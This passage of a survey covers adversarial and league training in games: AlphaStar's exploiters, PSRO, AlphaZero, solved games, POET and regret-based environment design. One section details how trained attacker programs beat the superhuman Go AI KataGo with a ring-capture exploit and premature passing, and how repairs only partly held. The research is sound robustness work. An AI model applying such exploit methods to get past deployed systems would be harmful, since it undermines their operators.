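Most of the cycling involved exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues counted sets of three players in the final league that beat one another in a loop, with each winning at least 70% of its games against the next. About 3,000,000 loops involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 involved main agents alone. Nine of the twelve learners were exploiters, but that would explain a ratio of less than 100 to 1, and the actual ratio is about 15,000 to 1. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

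In AlphaStar's league, an exploiter only had to find one flaw in the main agents. The system then stored a copy of it for the main agents to train against and usually reset the exploiter to its starting point. Exploiters could therefore specialise without weakening the final product, whereas in most co-evolving populations a player with one trick has to survive against everyone and disappears if the trick stops working. The main agents were never reset and had to retain an answer to every trick.

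The main agents' abilities were broad only within StarCraft II, and they didn't cover the whole game. Each main agent played only one race. A few weeks before the Battle.net tests, Blizzard, the game's maker, changed the set of maps in use. The researchers didn't retrain AlphaStar, and tested it only on the four maps that remained from the old set. They reported no results for the new maps.

A bank that hired attackers to test its fraud screen would benefit most if it paid them for finding any hole, however small, because it learns what to fix even from a hole that one attacker can use only once.

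### Losing to a cannon rush

The conditions on Battle.net suited AlphaStar because opponents didn't know they were playing it and rarely met it twice, so they couldn't study its habits and prepare. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the tests therefore don't measure how well it would resist exploitation under repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had lost to an early version, said he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

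*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reported from recordings of the Battle.net games that Grandmaster players had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. In a cannon rush, a Protoss player secretly builds defensive cannons next to the enemy base early in the game. AlphaStar reacted late because it rarely sent units to scout its opponent.

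This is a problem for the league because Vinyals and colleagues included a cannon rush among the 17 strategies they kept out of training to test whether the main agents were becoming more robust. The main agents improved against that set during training, but they could have done so without learning to beat every strategy in it. The program that played the cannon rush in the test also may not have played it as a skilled person would.

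The exploiters also got worse at beating the main agents as training continued. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. Huang and colleagues found the same decline when they rebuilt AlphaStar, but concluded that the exploiters were losing the ability to find weaknesses that were still there. Both explanations are probably partly true, but the cannon rushes support the second. An exploiter that restarts from imitation may be so far behind a main agent with weeks of training that the two disengage, as in the number games.

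### Smaller leagues

The problem is much worse with less computing power. For *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's league at Tencent, using a system that processed training data about a thirtieth as fast as AlphaStar's. They trained only Zerg players on one map. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few types of unit.

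After a reset, AlphaStar's exploiters could catch up with the main agents within a single training period. Giving the Tencent exploiters the same number of steps would have taken more than ten days per period, and with fewer steps they were too weak to threaten the main agent. Han and colleagues therefore stopped resetting all of them to the same point. Some exploiters started from networks trained on human games featuring one unit or tactic. Others continued from an earlier exploiter that still won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent, so their opponent was only slightly stronger.

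In week-long tests, these changes made the exploiters' strategies more varied and the main agents more robust. Han and colleagues then added some hand-written rules about which units to build, and a penalty that kept each learner close to its own version from about twelve hours earlier. The penalty brought the larger improvement, so varied exploiters don't fully explain the final agent's strength. Late in a 57-day run, that agent won 35 of 36 games against four highly ranked human players. It didn't have to use a camera, so the result is hard to compare with AlphaStar's.

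Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, gave the exploiters in their system, ROA-Star, more direction. In 30% of resets, an exploiter became a copy of the current main agent and practised one opening with which that agent often won. In another 50%, it returned to its imitation-trained starting point and practised an opening that the main agent carried out badly. In the rest, it trained like AlphaStar's exploiters. Huang and colleagues also trained the agents to predict what the opponent was building out of sight, and rewarded them for sending units to find out.

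After ten days of training, Huang and colleagues compared ROA-Star with their own copy of AlphaStar, trained on the same hardware, in matches against all the players from both leagues:

| | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against its worst opponent | 1% | 44% |

The copy of AlphaStar won most of its games, but one opponent beat it 99 times in 100. The comparison is probably unfair to the original, because TStarBot-X had already shown that AlphaStar's method works badly at a small scale.

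Huang and colleagues also tested repeated play, which AlphaStar's evaluation had avoided. Three of the world's top 40 Protoss professionals each played 20 games against ROA-Star on one map, and could watch recordings between games. ROA-Star won more than half its games against each of them at first, but its win rate dropped as they learned its habits and tried more strategies. The final scores were 12–8, 10–10 and 10–10. Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals never found a strategy that kept winning. But the win rate fell during the series, so 20 games may be too few to show where it would have levelled off.

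### Policy-space response oracles

AlphaStar's league is one version of a more general method. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, called it policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. A policy is a complete way of playing, such as a trained network, and an oracle is any procedure that finds a good reply to a given mixture of opponents. The method repeats four steps:

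1. Play all the policies found so far against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of policies for each side.
3. Train a new policy for each side against the other side's mixture, which stays fixed during training.
4. Add the new policies to the collection and start again.

The mixture chosen in the second step determines how the method learns. If it contains only the latest policy, each new policy learns to beat the one before it, and training on rock-paper-scissors cycles forever. If it weights all past policies equally, the method becomes fictitious play. If it is the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, the method is an older algorithm called double oracle.

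In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starts with rock, and the best reply is paper. With rock and paper in the table, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next reply is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No reply can gain anything against that, so the algorithm stops, having found the equilibrium only after adding every strategy in the game. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Policy Space Response Oracles* that the method will reach an equilibrium in any finite game if it always finds a better reply when one exists, but that in large games it usually runs out of computing power first.

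The equilibrium of a small table may also leave out policies that would matter in the full game, and a newcomer trained only against that equilibrium never learns to deal with them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the collection a minimum chance of being picked. Bighashdel and colleagues trace part of the method to co-evolution research. In that field, Ficici and Pollack had proposed a more selective kind of hall of fame in 2003, an archive that kept the strategies in the equilibrium of everything found so far.

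AlphaStar kept a table of results between players, but it weighted training opponents by win rate instead of solving the table for an equilibrium. It gave the exploiters fixed roles. It also kept improving the same main agents instead of training a new policy each round, so they didn't have to relearn the basics. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies the games needed to fill such a table as PSRO's main use of computation. For TStarBot-X, a tournament among only half of the 583 saved players took about 4 million matches.

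### Leagues since AlphaStar

Researchers now use parts of the league in much smaller projects. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes a league for the card game Coup in which a new exploiter starts from scratch each time the system saves a copy of the main learner. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pursuing drones and their target each play half their training games against the latest opponent and half against opponents chosen by prioritised fictitious self-play. The racing agents in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spend a quarter of their training against a fixed pool of 20 varied opponents, because a learner's past versions tend to share its style.

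Exploiters also seem to help outside games. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies groups of cooperating agents that have to stop a free-rider from taking more than its share. Each group faced a free-rider trained specifically against it and was scored on how much the free-rider could take. An unprotected group scores 6, and lower is better. Groups that had trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51. Groups that had trained against one fixed adversary learned much less about when to resist, and scored between 1.90 and 2.24.

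But an agent that resists the exploiters in its training can still lose to new ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares league training and PSRO with several other methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. The researchers froze each finished agent and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. League training and PSRO made the agents more robust, but every agent still lost more than half its games to its new opponent.

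## Board games and poker: strong, narrow and still beatable

Every agent in the Street Fighter test lost most of its games to a new opponent, so, as *Reinforcement Learning* concludes, none had reached an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game with fixed rules, an agent at equilibrium would have nothing more to learn from being attacked.

### Where the pressure ends

Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is the average result when both sides play an equilibrium strategy. An equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least this average result against any opponent, so no defeat reveals a weakness the player could fix. Once both players reach equilibrium, the arms race ends, because the rules never change.

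Checkers (draughts on an 8×8 board) has settled in this way. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the start until they reached those positions. A proof needs only one good answer to each opposing move, so they had to search only about 10¹⁴ of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, or one in five million.

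Before that, their program, Chinook, had competed with top human players. It narrowly lost a title match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1992, but by 1996 it was much stronger than any human. Since 2007 it has had a strategy that never loses, so playing against others can't improve its defense. But the proof doesn't always show how to win after an opponent makes a mistake, because guaranteeing a draw didn't require it.

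Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, announced that they had "essentially" solved a form of Texas hold'em with two players and fixed bet sizes. Their method is a kind of self-play. At each decision, the program keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each alternative would have done than its own choices. It then shifts towards the alternatives with the most regret.

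A perfect opponent could still beat the final strategy by an average of just under a thousandth of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. If this opponent played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, they would play about 61 million hands and expect to win about 60,000 big blinds. Luck would typically move that total by about 39,000, so they would still have more than a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

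A learner that has become unbeatable by reaching equilibrium can't get better at protecting itself, but it can still learn to win more from flawed opponents. An equilibrium strategy in poker can leave some of an opponent's mistakes unpunished, as the equal mixture does in rock-paper-scissors. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program that looks for an opponent's habits in the record of previous hands. In two miniature forms of poker, it won significantly more from flawed hand-written opponents and remained competitive against equilibrium strategies.

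### How AlphaZero learns

Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to solve, so programs have to improve by practice. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 as a successor to AlphaGo, starts with random play and the rules of the game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop of search, self-play and retraining:

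1. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each legal move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A search plays out many possible continuations. It prefers moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it hasn't tried much.
3. The share of the search that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, **π**. The program uses these to choose moves for both sides until the game ends with a result, z.
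4. Training adjusts the network so that **p** moves towards **π** and v towards z, and the new network plays the next games.

The training minimises

l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the legal moves a, and the last term keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, but the search spends 60%, 30% and 10% of its effort on them. The second term is then about 1.29. If the network learned to match the search exactly, it would fall to 0.90. If the network also estimated the result at 0.4 in a game that it went on to win, the first term would be 0.36.

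The loop works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network does alone. The network learns to predict the search's results directly, and the next search uses those improved predictions. But the network learns only about positions that its own games and searches reach.

### One method, three separate players

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi (Japanese chess) program Elmo after less than two, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol after eight. In 100-game matches, it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo. Stockfish had only a gigabyte of memory for storing its searches, so the chess result probably overstated AlphaZero's advantage.

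The researchers used the same method and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of random noise that makes the program try unusual moves, which depended on the typical number of legal moves. But they trained a separate network from scratch for each game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. Competition produced broad skill within each game but no transfer between games. Only the training method, which the researchers supplied, carried over.

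### Chess engines after decades of competition

Chess engines kept improving for two decades after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, mostly by refining the same design. The 2016 version of Stockfish, for example, scored positions using human-designed features, such as king safety and pawn placement, and combined these scores with a fast search that discarded unpromising lines. In its match against AlphaZero, it examined 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined only 80,000.

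Since then, the two designs have become more similar. In 2020, Stockfish's developers began replacing its hand-written scoring with a small neural network while keeping its fast search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, now uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It won the Top Chess Engine Championship's cup in 2023. *ChessArena* (2025) describes Stockfish as the most powerful engine today.

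After all this competition, the engines still play only chess and close variants of it. Stockfish's knowledge has proved useful in a related game, but only after people adapted it. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players can't see the whole board. Its developers combined Stockfish's function for scoring positions with a new search method that handles hidden information.

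General language models are far weaker at chess than engines. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated them by having them play an engine with adjustable strength, whose levels have estimated chess.com ratings. Only one of the models it rated, OpenAI's o3 on its low setting, rated above the average chess.com player, at 611. Magnus Carlsen, the site's highest-rated player, has 2839. *Game Arena* (2026) had newer models play one another. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came top with 1325 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 773, but these ratings only compare the models with each other. The researchers checked the games with Stockfish and found that the models differed mainly after the opening.

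Specialised training makes even a language model much stronger at chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates a rating of 2630 for one trained only on chess, based on games against weakened settings of Stockfish. The general model GPT-3.5 Turbo is rated about 1750. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from being general, because general models also get very little chess practice. More recent general models may have narrowed the gap.

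### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns through a version of AlphaZero's training loop. In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a new program only to beat it. The attacker had no access to KataGo's parameters, but its search could query KataGo's network for its reply to any move.

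To keep the two sides from disengaging, the researchers trained the attacker first against early versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and finally let KataGo search more before each move. They measure search in visits, the number of search steps per move.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 20 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers added a rule about when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

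When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the version with the new rule, they found a more serious weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than any human. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

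This attacker is a poor Go player. KataGo beats human amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker and the attacker beats KataGo, which forms a loop. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top model would lead us to expect few loops involving a player as strong as KataGo, but their board-game experiments included no player trained to exploit one particular opponent.

People can also use the attack without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a huge head start.

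### Three repairs

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The attacker's win rate fell to zero at 32 visits. But after more training against the repaired versions, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and tried two others. The first was a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker until its win rate levelled off, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

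The table shows the results against attackers that had trained specifically against each version. The last column gives the attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's:

| Defender | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| After 5 months of ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| After 1 year | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
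| After 1.4 years | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| After 1.4 years | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds against attackers | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Wang and colleagues had put the first attacker's compute at 14%, using a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute.) The attackers also differ from row to row, so the rising win rates after the first repair don't mean KataGo was getting weaker.

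The transformer had much less training than the other defenders, which explains the 467%. It also lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never played against it. The weakness therefore doesn't come from KataGo's type of network. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause, because an agent whose only opponent is equally strong and reasons in the same way has little reason to explore unusual positions.

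### An arms race without much breadth

Tseng and colleagues ran a full time-shift test, playing every attacker from the nine rounds against every defender. Given at least 16 visits, defenders typically beat all the earlier attackers, and attackers generally beat the earlier defenders. This is the pattern of an arms race rather than cycling. The defenders probably kept their old skills because their training data still included games from every round.

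But after nine rounds, KataGo had learned to handle the particular rings it had met and still lost to a new one. The researchers trained another attacker against only the final defender, starting from an early version of the original attacker. With 5% of the defender's compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits, using a ring with a different arrangement of stones around it. An amateur can defend against all of these rings, in most cases by first capturing the small group inside. Against the new ring, it is enough not to fill the last empty point next to one's own stones.

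The final defender was also worse at ordinary Go. With equal search, the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games, a gap of about 115 Elo points. This looks like a trade-off for becoming more general, and a small loss for a program so far above human level. The added generality protected it only partly, though the new attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the defender searched with 4,096 visits.

Another attack worked without rings. KataGo sometimes needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from capturing one stone in return. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits against the version whose training had included ring positions for a year.

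### Missing generality or unfinished training?

A perfect Go strategy exists, so in one sense every weakness in KataGo comes from incomplete training. There is evidence that more training could remove these weaknesses in practice. Defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that producing varied attackers with less compute might eventually make it possible to cover all the possible attacks. Wang and colleagues also found that attackers needed more compute for each gain in win rate after the first repair.

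The argument that KataGo lacks generality rests on how few examples people need. A novice can learn to stop the ring attack from a short explanation, whereas KataGo trained on ring positions for over a year and still lost to a new version of the attack. A system that has to train on each variant separately will stay beatable for as long as attackers can find new variants with little compute. After 1.4 years of repairs, attacks on KataGo took 9% as much compute as KataGo itself, about the same share as before, although both sides had used more compute in total and the attacks worked less often.

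Small games with a known solution help separate these explanations. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with those of a perfect solver. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square of a chocolate bar and removing it with everything below and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses.

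On a 10×11 Chomp board, the program matched the solver on only 47% of the moves that could be compared. In Connect Four it matched on 79%, but it made at least one mistake in each of its 60 games. Kong and colleagues then added a training term that rewarded the solver's moves. With this change, the program played all 60 Chomp games on the 10×11 board perfectly, so the network could represent the right moves, but ordinary self-play had failed to teach them. The training error had also levelled off early, so more self-play might not have helped.

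The solver's hints didn't always produce general understanding either. On the 10×11 board, the program with perfect games matched the solver in only 83% of 35 random positions. It had learned to win from the starting position better than to play from other positions. These experiments were much smaller than KataGo's training, so they are only suggestive, but they agree with the Go results. Self-play taught the programs to play the positions they usually reached, and they often played badly in others.

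Researchers don't appear to have published a repair since 2024 that withstands a newly trained Go attacker. Tseng and colleagues mention a partly transformer-based network that another team found more robust but still vulnerable to some ring positions. They also suggest defences that keep updating while attackers learn, and training methods that look for an equilibrium directly.

### Stratego

Stratego is the hardest classical game on which equilibrium-seeking methods have been tested. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of over 10³³ possible ways, whereas a Texas hold'em player holds one of 1,326 possible hands. Players have to bluff unpredictably, and how often a player should bluff in one situation depends on how often they would have bluffed in others. DeepMind (2022) reported that its program DeepNash, whose play converges towards a Nash equilibrium, had reached the all-time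 top three on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site.

A later Stratego program, Ataraxos, went further. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4 (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier attempts at Stratego had cost millions.

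Self-play in games with hidden information tends to cycle through strategies. Ataraxos counters this with regularisation, which limits swings between extreme strategies. Training begins with strong regularisation and large strategy changes, then reduces both together. A separate network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, and before each move the program tests its options against several of these guesses.

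As with AlphaZero, the method was more general than the programs it produced. Sokota and colleagues used it to build separate programs for a smaller version of Stratego, Hanabi (a cooperative card game) and dou dizhu (a Chinese card game of one player against two). Each matched or beat the best existing programs or players at its game.

Self-play without a league has also worked in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. AlphaStar's developers needed exploiters, but they were working on StarCraft II, a much more complex game.

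Ataraxos didn't learn during the series against Niemeijer, who knew this and had three weeks to look for a weakness. The series tests exploitability better than a single match would, but it still depends on what one person can find. People played KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had used the ring attack before a trained program found it.

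## Tasks that evolve along with the agent solving them

KataGo's attackers found positions it couldn't handle, but only in Go. To train a broader system, a developer can replace the opponent with a program that invents problems and changes them as the learner improves. This generator competes with the learner much as a parasite competes with its host. The main difficulty is stopping it from winning by setting unsolvable problems.

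### Sorting networks and their parasites

Hillis (1990) had an early success of this kind at the computer company Thinking Machines. *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* describes how he evolved sorting networks together with the tests they had to pass. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which checks two positions in a list of numbers and swaps the contents if they are out of order. Networks with fewer comparisons take less computation. For lists of 16 numbers, the best known network had 65 comparisons in 1962 and 60 by 1969.

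Suppose a sorting network for three numbers compares positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3, swapping them if they are out of order. Any sorting network can be checked using only lists of 0s and 1s, and there are eight of these for three numbers. This network sorts seven of them correctly but turns the eighth, 1-1-0, into 1-0-1. Comparing positions 1 and 2 again at the end fixes the flaw. A tester who tried one of the eight lists at random would miss the flaw seven times out of eight.

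Hillis evolved 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations and scored each by the share of test lists it sorted. To help the search, he started every network with 32 comparisons that most of the best known designs share. The best network used 65 comparisons. Typically, one or a few equally good designs spread through the population and progress stopped. Testing was also wasteful, because after the first few generations nearly all the networks passed most of the tests.

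He then added a population of parasites, each a set of 10 to 20 test lists. A parasite scored a point for every list that the network at its location failed to sort. If a flawed design became common, the tests that exposed it spread too, so the design lost its advantage. Populations no longer got stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations. The best network needed 61 comparisons, one more than the record.

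Hillis reports that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but gives only the best result from each method. He also tried varying the tests over time and from place to place without evolving them, but didn't publish those results. So it isn't clear how much of the gain required tests that responded to the networks. In Avida, parasites that changed without responding to their hosts produced part of the gain.

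Every list of numbers can be sorted, so none of Hillis's parasites could be an impossible test. They could still be too hard to be informative, and *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) suggests that making parasites less virulent helps with sorting networks too. The contest ends once a network sorts all 65,536 lists of sixteen 0s and 1s, because no parasite can then make it fail. That network sorts any 16 numbers correctly but can do nothing else.

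### POET

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that competition within a fixed task such as Go will never produce an AI system that can write poetry or invent mathematics, so the tasks have to change too. They built on a simpler method, minimal-criterion co-evolution, which Brant and Stanley had tried on mazes. This method keeps one population of mazes and one of programs that try to solve them. A program may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one program solves it.

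This rule excludes impossible mazes, and the mazes still become more complex over time. But the method doesn't reward a program for getting better at a maze it has already solved. It also discards any maze that is slightly too hard for the current programs, even if they could solve it with a little more training.

POET adds training. Its agents are small neural networks that control a simulated two-legged walker, seen from the side, on obstacle courses with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. An agent earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved if the agent reaches the end with at least 230 points. POET begins with one flat course and one untrained agent, and then repeats these steps:

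1. It picks courses on which the paired agent scores at least 200 and makes up to 512 altered copies of them, for example with slightly taller stumps or wider gaps.
2. It discards any copy on which the agent scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it gives priority to those least like the courses it already has. It keeps at most 20 active courses and removes the oldest to make room.
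3. It trains each agent on its own course. To do this, it tries 512 random variations of the agent's network and shifts the network towards those that scored well.
4. From time to time, it tries every agent on every other course. If a visitor does better than the resident agent, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Moving agents between courses produced some surprising improvements. In one run, the agent on flat ground learned to move forward in a crouch, which worked well enough there. POET then made a copy of the course with small stumps, where the crouching agent kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand up. When POET tried the standing agent on the original flat course, the agent replaced the croucher and went on to score 349. With the same amount of training, the croucher reached only 309.

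### Could the walkers have learned directly?

Wang and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on three difficult courses that POET had created and solved, each with a single type of obstacle. They did five runs per course, each for up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed to solve a course. These agents had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

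A second test used a staged curriculum, in which an agent started on flat ground and the researchers made the course harder in steps, towards the target course, whenever the agent was doing well. The agent got as much training as POET had used on the target's ancestors. Wang and colleagues graded the targets by how many of three thresholds they exceeded, for stump height, gap width and roughness. Agents trained on the staged curriculum often solved courses that exceeded one threshold, but fell well short on those that exceeded two or three.

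Transfer between courses was also essential. In three runs without it, POET solved no courses that passed all three thresholds.

These results show that a roundabout route can succeed where direct training fails, but the comparison favours POET because the targets were courses it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target set in advance. The direct methods might solve other courses that POET would never produce.

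POET also doesn't combine its agents into one walker that can handle every course. Like the bank's forty narrow fraud detectors, its agents are broad only as a collection, but in POET one specialist can be the starting point for training another.

POET is limited by its set of possible courses, since the obstacles come in a few types with fixed maximum sizes, and by computing power. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Courses that passed one threshold took an average of 638 rounds to solve, those that passed two took 1,180 and those that passed all three took 2,178, an increase of about 85% with each threshold. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), describes the original as a foundation for open-ended computation that still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

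### Paying the generator for regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points were hand-picked for one kind of walker. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) wanted the generator's reward to lead it to the right difficulty. A developer specifies which features of an environment can vary, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and the generator, a program, chooses the settings.

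Random environment settings rarely produce anything like a maze, and a generator rewarded for lowering the learner's score can simply wall off the goal.

Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent as a rival to the learner. Both attempt the same environment, and the generator's reward is the learner's regret, which PAIRED estimates as the difference between their scores:

regret = U(rival) − U(learner),

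where U is an agent's total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The generator and the rival are trained to increase this difference, and the learner to reduce it.

Suppose an agent scores 0 if it never reaches the goal and up to 1 if it gets there quickly:

| Maze | Rival's score | Learner's score | Generator's reward if paid for low learner scores | Generator's reward if paid for regret |
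|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly empty | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| One detour | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long and winding | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A generator rewarded for low scores gets as much reward from a maze with a walled-off goal as from a useful maze. If it is rewarded for regret instead, the walled-off goal earns it nothing, because the rival can't reach the goal either. The maze with one detour earns the most, because the rival gets through it quickly. The highest reward therefore comes from the easiest maze that the learner fails. Once the learner also scores 0.8 on that maze, the regret there falls to zero and the long maze earns the most, so the difficulty rises with the learner's skill.

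Dennis and colleagues proved that if the three programs reach an equilibrium in which the generator and the rival are jointly doing as well as they can, the learner has a minimax regret policy. Such a policy minimizes the largest gap, over all possible environments, between the learner's score and the best achievable score. Under some conditions on the rewards, if a single policy can succeed in every environment where success is possible, a minimax regret policy does so.

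In tests on mazes designed by people, agents trained with PAIRED solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents whose generator was rewarded for their low scores managed 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. PAIRED agents could solve a wider range of mazes, but the gain was from a modest base, and the task was still to reach a goal on a grid.

However, the proof assumes that the rival plays as well as possible. If the rival can't solve a solvable maze, PAIRED treats that maze as unsolvable. A generator and two learners can therefore settle in a mediocre state, leaving many solvable mazes that none of them has an incentive to explore.

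### When the estimate of regret is wrong

PAIRED's generator also adapts slowly. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) contrasts it with prioritised level replay, which draws levels (individual environments, such as single mazes) at random instead of designing them. It stores the levels where the learner seems to have most to gain and trains the learner on them again, similar to how a hall of fame stores past opponents. A later method, ACCEL, also makes random changes to the stored levels, much as POET does. According to *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), this makes the levels more complex very quickly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies prioritised level replay and ACCEL to agents that learn the wrong goal because it happened to coincide with the intended one in training.

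These methods have no rival agent, so they estimate regret from the learner's own predictions. One estimate is the highest score the learner has ever had on a level minus the score it now predicts. If it once scored 1 and now predicts 0.3, the estimate is 0.7. But the estimate is also 0.7 if the learner scores 1 every time and wrongly predicts 0.3.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that this is a serious problem in practice. They took an agent trained to steer a simulated robot around obstacles and tested it on 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it always failed to those it always solved. The usual estimates correlated more with its success rate than with its remaining room to improve, so agents were spending much of their training on levels they had already mastered. In a version with several robots, the leading methods did no better than training on random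 levels.

The theory seems sound, since regret worked well in simple settings where Rutherford and colleagues could calculate it exactly. For other settings, they replaced the regret estimate with p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the learner solves the level. AlphaStar used the same formula to find opponents close to the learner in skill.

Rutherford and colleagues' algorithm runs the agent on 5,000 random levels, stores the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p), and draws half of the training levels from that store and half at random. It repeats the selection every 50 training rounds. They report that it beat the regret-based methods in all four domains they tried. They also introduced a stricter test, which runs each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels and then retests it on the small percentage where it did worst.

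The new rule scores a level zero if the learner never solves it, no matter how close the learner comes. A harder level therefore becomes useful only after the learner solves it by luck. The levels also come from random sampling, so the learner is unlikely to see structures that the sampler almost never produces.

### Regret that can't be reduced

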